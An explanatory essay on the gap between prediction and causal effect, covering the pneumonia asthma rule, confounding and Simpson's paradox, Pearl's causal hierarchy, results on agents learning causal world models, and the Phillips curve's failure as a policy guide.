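# Why strong predictive AI models can still give bad advice about interventions

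## What a forecast says and what a decision needs

A predictive model uses observations about a case to estimate the probability of a future outcome, such as a patient dying or a borrower defaulting. People mostly consult such models to make decisions, and they have more reason to do so now that AI systems forecast world events about as well as the best human forecasters. But a decision usually depends on a different probability, that of the outcome if the person deciding takes a particular action. The two probabilities can differ greatly even when the model passes every ordinary test of accuracy. Medical researchers encountered this problem in the 1990s with a set of models for pneumonia.

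### The pneumonia models

A group at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to lower the cost of care by finding pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Each method used up to 46 facts about a patient on arrival, such as age, other illnesses, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The team fitted the models on 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest. The models did well. Among the 30% of test patients whom a model ranked as most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

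One method in the project produced readable if-then rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one rule, from one of the datasets, was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so the team asked them about the rule. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017). People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the 14,199 records and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also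 appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

The asthma rule is correct as a forecast. Few asthmatic patients will die so long as hospitals keep rushing them into intensive care, and Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for future claims would do well to use the rule. But using the rule to send asthmatic patients home could kill them, because they would lose the treatment that produced the low death rate. No patient was harmed this way. The most accurate model was a neural network, which nobody could inspect. The team assumed it had learned the asthma pattern and perhaps others like it, so they judged it too risky for real patients and went forward with logistic regression, a simpler method whose asthma term they could see and change.

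Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, describe the problem as a confusion between two questions. The researchers had data on how likely a patient was to survive with usual inpatient care, but they wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. Cooper and colleagues explicitly stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-Based Decision Support Models*, acknowledged that a model built on inpatients alone could only learn to predict inpatient deaths. Because of this confusion, Lasko and colleagues object to Caruana and colleagues' proposal to delete the asthma term or have an expert redraw it. The objection seems right, because any sign of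 illness that prompted doctors to act early will look safer in these records than it is, and an expert will catch only the cases that contradict common sense.

Intensive care is also the doctors' explanation for the pattern, and nobody in the project measured it. Zein, Love and Erzurum (2017), in *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality*, started from the hypothesis that the overactive immune response in asthma helps the body clear bacteria. In later US hospital data on patients with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections, asthma was associated with much lower odds of dying in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.41 according to Medical Xpress' *Protective association identified for asthma against sepsis* (2017). Patients with asthma would keep some of this protection at home if biology explains the pattern, but none if intensive care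 does. The advice about sending them home therefore depends on the explanation, even though the forecast of inpatient deaths is the same either way.

### Forecasts, interventions and two kinds of probability

A forecast, or prediction, is an estimate of how likely an outcome is, given what someone has observed and assuming things continue to work as they usually do. An intervention is an action that sets a variable instead of letting its usual causes set it. Observational data, such as the pneumonia records, show what happened when nobody assigned the variable of interest for a study. Interventional data show what happened after somebody deliberately set the variable, ideally at random.

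P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among cases where X is observed, while P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if an intervention brings X about. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose structural causal models define it exactly. In the pneumonia case, the models estimated P(death | asthma) among patients whom doctors had already decided to admit, but the admitting doctor needed P(death | asthma, do(send home)).

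The treatment effect is the difference in outcome between taking an action and not taking it. For a yes-or-no outcome Y and an action X, it equals P(Y | do(X)) minus P(Y | do(not X)). For outcomes on a scale, researchers often give the effect in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome to compare results across scales. For example, a tutoring scheme that adds 5 points to a test score with an SD of 25 has an effect of 0.2 SD.

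In clinical research, *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between the risk "under current care", which a standard model estimates, and the "potential risks" a patient would face with and without a treatment. Researchers often confuse the two. All 58 studies in one review of prediction models for patients on heart-lung support had used only patients who received that support, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

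### Why the two probabilities differ

The most familiar reason is confounding. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two move together. Van Geloven and colleagues take an example from PREDICT, a model of heart disease and stroke risk built on data from more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure pills, the model predicts a five-year risk of 15%. Changing only the entry for pills to "no" lowers the prediction to 11%. But she should not stop taking them. Doctors prescribe the pills to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk of heart disease, and the model has no entry for that history.

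Some invented figures show how a helpful drug can look harmful. Suppose 2,000 people, half of them with a history of high blood pressure, and count those who fall ill within five years:

| | Takes pills | Takes no pills |
|---|---|---|
| History of high blood pressure | 128 of 800 (16%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| No such history | 4 of 100 (4%) | 54 of 900 (6%) |
| Everyone | 132 of 900 (14.7%) | 94 of 1,100 (8.5%) |

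The pills appear to help in every row except the bottom one, where they appear to do harm because most of the people who take them were at high risk to begin with. Suppose the differences within the other rows are the pills' real effects. If all 2,000 people took the pills, 16% of one half and 4% of the other would fall ill, or 10% overall. If nobody took them, 13% would fall ill. So P(illness | pills) is about 6 percentage points higher than P(illness | no pills), while the treatment effect is a reduction of 3 points.

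Reverse causation means that the outcome, or an early stage of it, brings about the supposed cause. People who have taken a painkiller in the past ten minutes are much more likely than others to have a headache, so a model could predict headaches fairly well from recent painkiller use, but taking the painkillers away would not cure the headaches. Forecasts of future outcomes can have the same problem, because illnesses often begin long before they are diagnosed. Someone who gives up smoking because of a worrying cough may enter the records as a non-smoker who fell ill soon afterwards.

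Selection is harder to spot because it arises from which cases enter the data. Restaurants in bad locations that have stayed open for years tend to serve good food, since those with a bad location and bad food have closed. Among the surviving restaurants, a bad location therefore predicts good food, but moving a restaurant to a bad location would not improve its food. Van Geloven and colleagues explain the "obesity paradox" the same way. In several datasets of heart patients, obese patients die less often than others. Obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so patients who developed a heart condition without being obese are more likely to have had some other cause, perhaps a genetic one, which may be deadlier. Advising heart patients to gain weight would not remove that other cause.

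Adding variables to the model does not reliably help, although in the table above, knowing each person's history makes it possible to compare like with like. In a study of COVID-19 deaths among more than 17 million British adults, smokers appeared to have a lower risk than non-smokers. One likely reason is that the model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, and holding that disease fixed hides part of the harm from smoking. The researchers had warned against reading their model causally. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers at first did so anyway, and France nearly left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

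### Why random assignment removes the difference

Suppose a coin toss alone decides which of the 2,000 people take the pills. Each group then has about 500 people with a history of high blood pressure and 500 without. Of the 1,000 who take the pills, 80 with a history and 20 without fall ill, or 10% overall. Of the 1,000 who do not, 100 with a history and 30 without fall ill, or 13%. These are the illness rates under the two interventions, and the researcher got them without knowing who had a history of high blood pressure, or even that it mattered. The coin toss breaks the link between the treatment and everything that would normally influence who gets it, so P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) are equal.

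The coin toss also rules out reverse causation, because an illness cannot influence how the coin lands. Selection does not distort the comparison either, as long as people join the study before the toss and the researchers follow all of them to the end. Only chance differences between the groups remain, and these shrink as the groups get larger. In their earlier preprint, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) say that purely predictive methods can give predictions about interventions only when the data come from randomised trials. They add that trials are often small and admit only certain kinds of patient, whose results may not carry over to everyone else.

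Trials also can't always be run. Cooper and colleagues considered the ideal experiment, which would randomly assign pneumonia patients to home or a hospital ward, but rejected it as unethical because some severely ill people would have been sent home. They suggested testing the model's advice instead, by randomising which doctors received it when deciding whom to admit and comparing how the two groups' patients fared.

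### What accuracy scores measure

The claim that a model predicts well usually rests on two properties, calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to rank cases. It is usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The readable model of Caruana and colleagues scored 0.857 on the pneumonia data, so given a random patient who died and a random patient who survived, it assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time.

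A model can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. A model that gave every pneumonia patient an 11% risk of death would be nearly perfectly calibrated but would have no discrimination. Halving all of a good model's predicted risks would leave its AUC unchanged but ruin its calibration.

Neither score could have revealed the asthma problem, because researchers compute both on held-out records, and the asthmatic patients in those records had also gone to intensive care. Deleting the asthma term would, if anything, have made the model's scores slightly worse. Cooper and colleagues concluded that a useful decision aid probably needs high predictive accuracy, but that accuracy alone is not enough.

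### When a forecast is enough

Plenty of decisions need only P(Y | X). *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) contrasts one such decision with one that needs more. Someone who sees clouds must decide whether to take an umbrella to work, and a policymaker facing a drought must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. A good forecast is enough for the umbrella decision, because carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. The rain dance is worth paying for only if it causes rain, and a weather forecast provides no evidence about that.

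Their formula separates the two needs. Write π for the payoff, X₀ for the action and Y for the outcome. The gain from a little more of the action is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct value of the action, with the outcome held fixed. It depends on Y, since an umbrella is worth more in the rain, so a forecast of Y helps to estimate it. The second term multiplies the value of the outcome by how much the action changes the outcome, which is a causal quantity. The second term is zero for the umbrella, which has no effect on the rain, and the first term is zero for the rain dance, which is worth doing only if it brings rain.

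A forecast alone is therefore enough when the action does not alter the predicted outcome and the decision-maker already knows what the action is worth given that outcome. The second condition is easy to overlook because everyone knows that umbrellas keep people dry in the rain. But that is causal knowledge, and it has to come from somewhere other than the forecast.

Kleinberg and colleagues' main example, hip and knee replacement among older Americans, shows how much care it takes to meet the conditions. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it makes little sense for someone who will die within the year. Using insurance claims from before the operation, the researchers predicted who would die between one and twelve months after it. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. In a simulation, giving that tenth's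 operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk would have avoided about 10,500 futile operations a year, but it would also have postponed surgery for some 38,500 people who would have lived. To meet the first condition, the researchers left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery might have caused. For the second, they had to check whether the riskiest patients might also benefit most from a new joint. They had only indirect evidence, such as doctor visits for joint pain, and this did not differ much with predicted risk.

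Some decisions fall in between. As van Geloven and colleagues note, a doctor who knows that a patient's risk would be low without treatment can leave the patient untreated, whatever the size of the treatment effect. One interventional probability is then enough, but it has to be the risk without treatment, which a model trained on a mixture of treated and untreated patients does not estimate. The decision to admit a pneumonia patient fails the first condition, since the care a patient receives helps determine whether the patient lives.

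## Theory: why observed patterns do not settle what an action would do

The pneumonia researchers could have collected ten times as many hospital records and still not known what happens to asthmatic patients whom doctors send home. In general, different causal structures can produce exactly the same observational data even when an action would have different effects under each, including helping under one and harming under another. Researchers can use the mathematics of causation to work out the range of effects consistent with the data and which extra assumptions would narrow it to a single answer.

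### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes how a system produces its data. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four parts:

- background variables, U, whose values come from outside the model
- the variables that the model explains, V
- a function for each variable in V, which computes its value from background variables and other members of V
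- the probabilities of the background variables' values

The functions represent causal mechanisms, and they must not form a loop in which a variable helps to determine itself.

In a simple dice game, someone rolls two dice out of sight and reports only their sum, X, and the first die minus the second, Y. The dice, U₁ and U₂, are the background variables, and the functions are X = U₁ + U₂ and Y = U₁ − U₂. The difference is zero in one roll out of six. A player who hears that the sum is 2 knows that both dice show a one, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. If the person rolling instead decides to report a sum of 2 every time, the constant 2 replaces the function for X in the model, and nothing else changes. The difference is still zero in one roll out of six, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6.

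The do-operator replaces the function that normally sets X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and the background probabilities unchanged. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y in the modified model. This definition assumes that an action can change one mechanism without disturbing the rest. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) call this assumption autonomy in *Causal Inference*, a review of the field's main frameworks.

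### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three layers, which he also calls the ladder of causation.

| Layer | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing (association) | How likely is Y among cases where X is observed? | What share of the patients who took the drug survived? |
| Doing (intervention) | How likely would Y be if someone set X? | What share would survive if everyone took the drug? |
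| Imagining (counterfactuals) | Given what did happen, how likely would Y have been if X had been different? | Would this patient, who went without the drug and died, have lived with it? |

Forecasts belong to the layer of seeing, and treatment effects belong to the layer of doing. A complete structural causal model can be used to answer questions in all three layers, and the answers can conflict. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with an invented disease to which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant. The drug raises the survival rate of resistant patients from 70% to 100% but lowers everyone else's from 30% to zero. Doctors usually prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure and withhold it from the rest. Nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure, and no other patients do.

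About 74% of the patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet if everyone took it, only the resistant quarter would live. If nobody took it, 70% of that quarter and 30% of the others would live, or 40% overall. The drug is therefore associated with a survival rate 42 percentage points higher, but giving it to everyone instead of no one would lower survival by 15 points. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug. Under the doctors' usual practice, 44% of all patients survive, which is better than treating everyone or no one. An analyst who saw the 42-point gap and recommended the drug for all would, if followed, lower survival from 44% to 25%.

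Experiments answer questions about doing, but they often cannot answer questions about imagining, such as what would have happened to a particular person under a different treatment. Suppose that in a large trial half the patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it. The treatment might have no effect on anyone, or it might save half of the patients and kill the other half. The trial results would be the same, but a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first case and lived without it in the second. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, explain that randomisation reveals how outcomes are distributed under each treatment, but not how one person's outcomes under the two treatments are related. They add that a counterfactual quantity need not improve a decision if the separate distributions already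 answer the question. Someone choosing between actions often needs only answers about doing, so the gap between seeing and doing matters most for advice.

### Three models with identical data

The size of that gap is easiest to see with two yes-or-no variables. Let X = 1 mean that a patient has an operation, and Y = 1 that the patient is well a year later. Each is 1 half the time, and they agree in 90% of cases:

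| | Well (Y = 1) | Not well (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Operation (X = 1) | 45% | 5% |
| No operation (X = 0) | 5% | 45% |

In these data, a patient who has had the operation has a 90% chance of being well, and one who has not has a 10% chance. A model that predicts these probabilities is perfectly calibrated, and no model could predict better from X alone. But at least three different mechanisms could have produced the table.

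In model A, the operation works. A fair coin decides who has it, and Y then matches X 90% of the time.

In model B, the operation has no effect. Half the patients are strong to begin with, and a hidden variable U indicates which ones. Surgeons operate on all the strong patients and none of the weak ones, so X always equals U. With or without the operation, 90% of strong patients and 10% of weak patients are well a year later.

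In model C, the operation is harmful. Strong patients who have the operation and weak patients who do not have the same outcomes as in model B. But a weak patient who had the operation would never recover, and a strong patient who went without it would always recover. Since surgeons operate only on the strong, neither of these cases appears in the records.

All three models produce the table above exactly. To find the effect of the operation, one sets X to 1 for everyone, then to 0 for everyone, and compares the results. In models B and C, half of the patients are strong and half are weak whichever value X is set to, so each probability is the average of the probabilities for strong and weak patients.

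| | P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) | P(Y = 1 given do(X = 0)) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.10 | +0.80 |
| Model B | ½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.50 | ½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.50 | 0 |
| Model C | ½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0 = 0.45 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.55 | −0.10 |

Operating on everyone would be excellent advice in model A, pointless in model B and harmful in model C. A forecaster with data from any of the three would make the same forecasts and get the same accuracy score.

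### How far the data narrow the answer

The data do rule some things out. In 1990 the economist Charles Manski worked out the range of effects that remain possible when one makes no assumption about how people came to be treated. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) restates the argument for yes-or-no variables. It starts by splitting the population into those who had the treatment and those who did not. Writing Y₁ for a person's outcome with the treatment,

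P(Y₁ = 1) = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 1) × P(X = 1) + P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0) × P(X = 0)

For the operation, the first product is 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45, which comes from the records. The second depends on the unknown share of unoperated patients who would have been well after an operation. That share could be anything from 0 to 1, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) lies between 0.45 and 0.95. By the same reasoning, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) lies between 0.05 and 0.55. The effect therefore lies between 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 and 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.90.

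Model C gives exactly the lower limit. The opposite model, in which the operation would cure every weak patient and no strong patient would recover without it, gives the upper limit. Narrowing this range requires an added assumption, because a model exists for every value inside it.

For yes-or-no variables, the highest possible effect is the share of cases in which X and Y agree, here +90 percentage points, and the lowest is minus the share in which they disagree, here −10. The two shares add up to 100%, so the range is always 100 points wide, and it always includes zero. Without any data, the effect could lie anywhere from −100 to +100 points, so the data cut the range in half. Even a perfect positive correlation, which would let a forecaster be right every time, would leave a range from 0 to +100 points. It would rule out average harm but would not show that the action has any effect.

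An assumption can narrow the range. For example, assuming that the operation never makes a patient worse rules out every value below zero. But the records don't support that assumption, and it is false in model C.

### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the three models are typical. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem establishes that a higher layer almost never "collapses" to a lower one. Collapse would mean that every model matching the true one on all lower-layer facts also matches it on all higher-layer facts. If doing collapsed to seeing, anyone could work out the effects of actions from correlations.

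"Almost never" here means that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over such models has zero probability of being one in which layers collapse. Exceptions can still exist, just as a dart can land on the exact centre of a board even though that point has no area. In one exception, a coin toss sets X, and Y copies X. An experimenter who has learned how that system responds to interventions can also answer every counterfactual question about it.

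That exception concerns the step from doing to imagining. Bareinboim and colleagues found no exceptions for the step from seeing to doing. For any model, they show how to build another that produces the same observational data but in which some action has a different effect. If the variables are related to each other, the new model can have a single hidden variable drive all of them, much as in model B, which keeps the relationships but removes the effects. If the variables are unrelated, the new model can add an effect that doesn't show up in the data, so the absence of a correlation does not prove that an action is useless. In one of their examples, treatment and recovery are independent, with each of the four combinations occurring a quarter of the time. These data fit a treatment that does nothing, but also one that would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75% if everyone took it.

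The theorem also explains why more data and more computation do not settle what an action would do. Extra records bring the estimates in the operation table closer to 45%, 5%, 5% and 45%, but models A, B and C all produce exactly those numbers. A larger neural network may find subtler patterns in the records, but those patterns are also facts about seeing, and they are the same in all three models. The remaining uncertainty therefore does not depend on sample size, and Bareinboim and colleagues make the same point about computing time and memory. The theorem assumes that all of the information comes from the lower layer. Books and articles report the results of many experiments, so whether the theorem limits a model trained on text is a separate question.

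### Adjustment and the kidney stone data

The theorem means that causal inference from observational data requires assumptions. With the right assumptions, an analyst can sometimes identify an effect exactly, which means showing that the assumptions and the data together allow only one value. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as saying that causal inference from observational data is impossible.

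The most common method is back-door adjustment. In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. A back-door path is a route between X and Y that starts with an arrow pointing into X, such as the route through a confounder. Suppose that a set of recorded variables, Z, blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that X influences. Then

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

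where the sum runs over all values z. The ordinary conditional probability has nearly the same formula:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z | X)

The ordinary and adjusted probabilities differ only in how they weight each group. The ordinary probability uses the group's share of the people who happened to have X, while the adjusted probability uses its share of the whole population, because an intervention that sets X for everyone does not change Z.

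A standard teaching example uses real data on kidney stones from *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986), which compared the results of 1,052 patients. The example uses the 350 patients who had open surgery and the 350 who had a keyhole operation. It leaves out the rest, who had shock wave treatment, alone or combined with the keyhole operation. Treatment counted as successful if after three months the stones had gone or measured less than 2 mm. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and the keyhole operation in 83%.

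Later works on causal inference, such as *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) and *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017), split these patients by the size of their stones:

| | Open surgery | Keyhole operation |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones (357 patients) | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones (343 patients) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
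| All (700 patients) | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than keyhole surgery for both small and large stones, but worse overall. The blood pressure figures showed the same kind of reversal, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. In the surgery data, it arises because doctors considered stone size when choosing a treatment. Three quarters of the open surgery patients had large stones, which are harder to clear, compared with less than a quarter of the keyhole patients.

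Small stones made up 357/700, or 51%, of all cases and large stones 49%. Using these weights for both treatments gives

- open surgery: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833
- keyhole operation: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

After adjustment, the success rates are about 83% for open surgery and 78% for the keyhole operation, almost the reverse of the unadjusted rates.

Manski's bounds show how much this result depends on assumptions. Without any assumptions, the data from the same 700 patients are compatible with open surgery being anywhere from 52 points worse to 48 points better than the keyhole operation. Narrowing that range to a single figure of 5 points requires assuming that stone size, sorted into just two classes, was the only thing that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If surgeons also reserved one of the operations for frailer patients, the adjusted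 figure is wrong, and the error would not be visible in the table.

We cannot tell from the numbers alone whether adjusting is right. Suppose the rows of the table recorded low and high inflammation a week after treatment, with every count the same. Inflammation would then be a result of the treatment, and adjusting for it would hide the keyhole operation's benefit. If there were no confounders, the raw figures of 78% and 83% would be the right ones to compare. To choose correctly, we need to know that patients had their stones before their operations, which the table does not record.

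Adjustment also requires some overlap, meaning that patients of every kind sometimes get each treatment. There is overlap for stone size, though only 80 patients with large stones had the keyhole operation. There is none for strength in models B and C, where every strong patient had the operation and no weak patient did. An analyst therefore could not have told the two models apart even if the hospital had recorded who was strong.

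Later research gives a more mixed picture than the adjusted result. *Percutaneous nephrolithotomy versus open surgery for surgical treatment of patients* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of the two operations for staghorn stones, which are large and branching. The keyhole operation left fewer patients free of stones at first, but the final rates did not differ significantly, and it caused fewer complications. These were different patients, treated in many hospitals, so the comparison cannot establish whether the 5-point advantage was real in 1986. But the difference in complications shows that a surgeon choosing between the operations would need to know about more outcomes than the one in the table.

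Other methods use a variable that affects the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome, or restrict the mathematical form of the mechanisms. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, point out that observational data are enough to recover the whole model if there are no hidden common causes, all effects are linear and the random noise does not follow a bell curve. But they also argue that assumptions strong enough to permit causal inference are, in general, ones that no statistical test can verify. Their formal proof concerns the step from experiments to counterfactuals, but the operation example shows the same problem in the step from seeing to doing. Models A, B and C produce the same records, so no test that uses only those records can distinguish between them. Support for the assumption has to come from experiments or from other knowledge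 of how the system works.

### What a good decision-maker must have learned

Many AI systems cope with new tasks and situations although nobody gave them a causal model, but they may have learned one. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that a system that copes well enough with enough changes must have learned a causal model, whatever its design or training. This is the best theoretical reason to expect highly capable systems to give good advice about interventions.

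Their proof concerns an agent that observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a score. Its regret is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible one. The researchers consider interventions on the environment's variables, such as fixing one at a constant value, reversing it, or choosing at random between several such changes. The agent is told what the change is but cannot practise first. If it still makes the best decision after every change of this kind, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal diagram, with all the probabilities, for everything that affects its score. This holds for almost all decision problems, in the same sense of "almost" as before. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model can make good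 decisions after such changes.

The three models of the operation show how the reconstruction works. Suppose a gambler must guess whether a patient will be well, and is told only that someone has made every patient have the operation. The best guess is "well" in model A, where the chance of being well is 90%, and "not well" in model C, where it is 45%. In model B, the two guesses are equally good. A gambler who always makes the best guess must know something that the hospital records do not contain.

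An onlooker can even recover the exact probabilities. Suppose the gambler learns that with probability r someone will make the patient ill regardless, and otherwise the patient will have the operation. In model A the chance of being well is then 0.90 × (1 − r), which falls below one half when r passes 4/9. A perfect gambler changes the guess at exactly that point, so an onlooker who sees where the guess changes can calculate the 0.90. Richens and Everitt's proof repeats this step until it has recovered every mechanism. The method also works with imperfect agents. In their simulations of 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables each, it found the right causal structure about 90% of the time, even when they allowed a regret of up to 30% of the difference in value between the two possible decisions.

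This result does not conflict with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because Richens and Everitt place no limit on how the agent learned. It may have run experiments or started with good assumptions. They state that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. An agent trained only on the hospital records, without such assumptions, cannot become the perfect gambler.

The result also does not apply to a model merely because it predicts well. Richens and Everitt count prediction as a kind of decision, since a classifier decides which label to give, but they require good performance after interventions. A gambler who guesses from undisturbed hospital records will be right 90% of the time in all three models, so that success cannot be used to tell which model is true. The pneumonia models were also tested on undisturbed records. To apply the theorem to a system that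 will give advice on interventions, one would first need evidence that the system performs well when someone intervenes, which is what is in doubt.

The result also applies only to agents that can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect that coping with fewer would still require some causal knowledge. The proof covers only decisions that do not affect the outcome through the environment, so it applies to guessing whether a patient will recover but not to choosing the treatment. They expect the result to extend to such choices because the restriction mostly serves to simplify the proof.

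Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents whose actions do change the world. Here the agent sees the full state of its environment, and each action leads to a new state with some probability. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. Since the agent chooses its own actions and nothing is hidden from it, the estimates describe what its actions would do. The researchers asked what an agent must know if it can achieve many different goals, each consisting of up to n steps in order, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent. They proved that its choices determine every transition probability P to within

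√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

An agent that handles goals of 101 steps with a failure rate of 10% must have the probability of a transition right to within about 0.075 if the true probability is 0.5. The proof again relies on offering the agent a choice between two goals and observing which it pursues, because a competent agent will pick the one it is more likely to achieve.

However, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model, even if it performs perfectly, because its choices imply nothing about the transition probabilities. Inferring a world model from an agent's competence therefore requires that the agent succeed at long tasks involving many successive actions, not just at a narrow task.

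A test of a method for recovering world models from agents' behaviour used a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents learned to reach longer goals, the recovered models became more accurate, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The agents had learned from records of actions chosen at random, so they had interventional data, which a forecaster trained on ordinary records does not have.

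Richens and colleagues also found that pursuing new goals in a familiar environment takes less causal knowledge than coping with changes to that environment. If two features of the environment always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other. It needs that knowledge only if someone intervenes on one of them directly. An AI system could therefore be very good at reaching its goals and still be wrong about what would happen if someone else changed a part of the environment that its own actions had never changed separately.

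## Theory and history: the Lucas critique and the failure of the Phillips curve as a policy guide

The previous section's definition of an intervention assumes that an action can change one mechanism and leave the rest alone. Economic policy often violates that assumption, because people notice when policy changes and adjust their behaviour. The best-known example is the Phillips curve, a link between inflation and unemployment that many economists in the 1960s took as a guide to policy. It suggested that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation. By the end of the 1970s, the United States had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

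### How a correlation became a policy menu

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study showing that British wages between 1861 and 1957 had risen quickly when unemployment was low and slowly when it was high. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for the United States, using price inflation instead of wage growth, and called it a menu of choices between unemployment and inflation. They estimated that stable prices would require unemployment of 5–6%, and that reducing it to 3% might mean inflation of 4–5% a year. They also warned that the policies of the next few years could shift the curve, but people paid less attention to this warning than to the estimated trade-off.

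Large statistical models of the economy gave the idea more authority. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas traced the trade-off in these models back to 1955. He wrote that people were taking the case for sustained inflation more seriously than they had for decades, and that this case rested entirely on simulations.

Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had separately objected in the late 1960s that wage bargains depend on the inflation both sides expect, because workers and employers care about what wages will buy. If prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms sell, and firms hire more people. Once workers expect the higher inflation, they ask for wages that make up for it, and firms no longer have a reason for the extra hiring. Unemployment then returns to what Friedman called its natural rate, while inflation stays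 high. Friedman guessed that the initial benefit would last two to five years and that full adjustment might take a couple of decades.

### Inflation and unemployment from 1961 to 1980

The annual averages published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics show how the relationship changed:

| Year | Unemployment | Consumer price inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| 1963 | 5.7% | 1.3% |
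| 1965 | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 1971 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| 1974 | 5.6% | 11.0% |
| 1975 | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| 1979 | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| 1980 | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Until 1969 the menu looked accurate. Unemployment fell by about half as inflation rose, and the country ended the decade near the point that Samuelson and Solow had marked for low unemployment. After that the curve gave no useful guidance. Unemployment was between 5.6% and 5.9% in 1963, 1971, 1974 and 1979, but inflation in those years ranged from 1.3% to 11.3%.

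The episode refutes the claim that the curve of the 1960s was a stable tradeoff between inflation and unemployment, but it can't show on its own why the curve moved. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973–74 and more than doubled around 1979, and an oil shock can raise both inflation and unemployment whatever people expect. We can't observe what would have happened if the United States had faced the same oil shocks but kept inflation at 1%. It is also unclear how far governments deliberately based policy on the tradeoff. The economist James Forder argues in *Macroeconomics and the Phillips Curve Myth* (2014) that much of the usual story is a legend.

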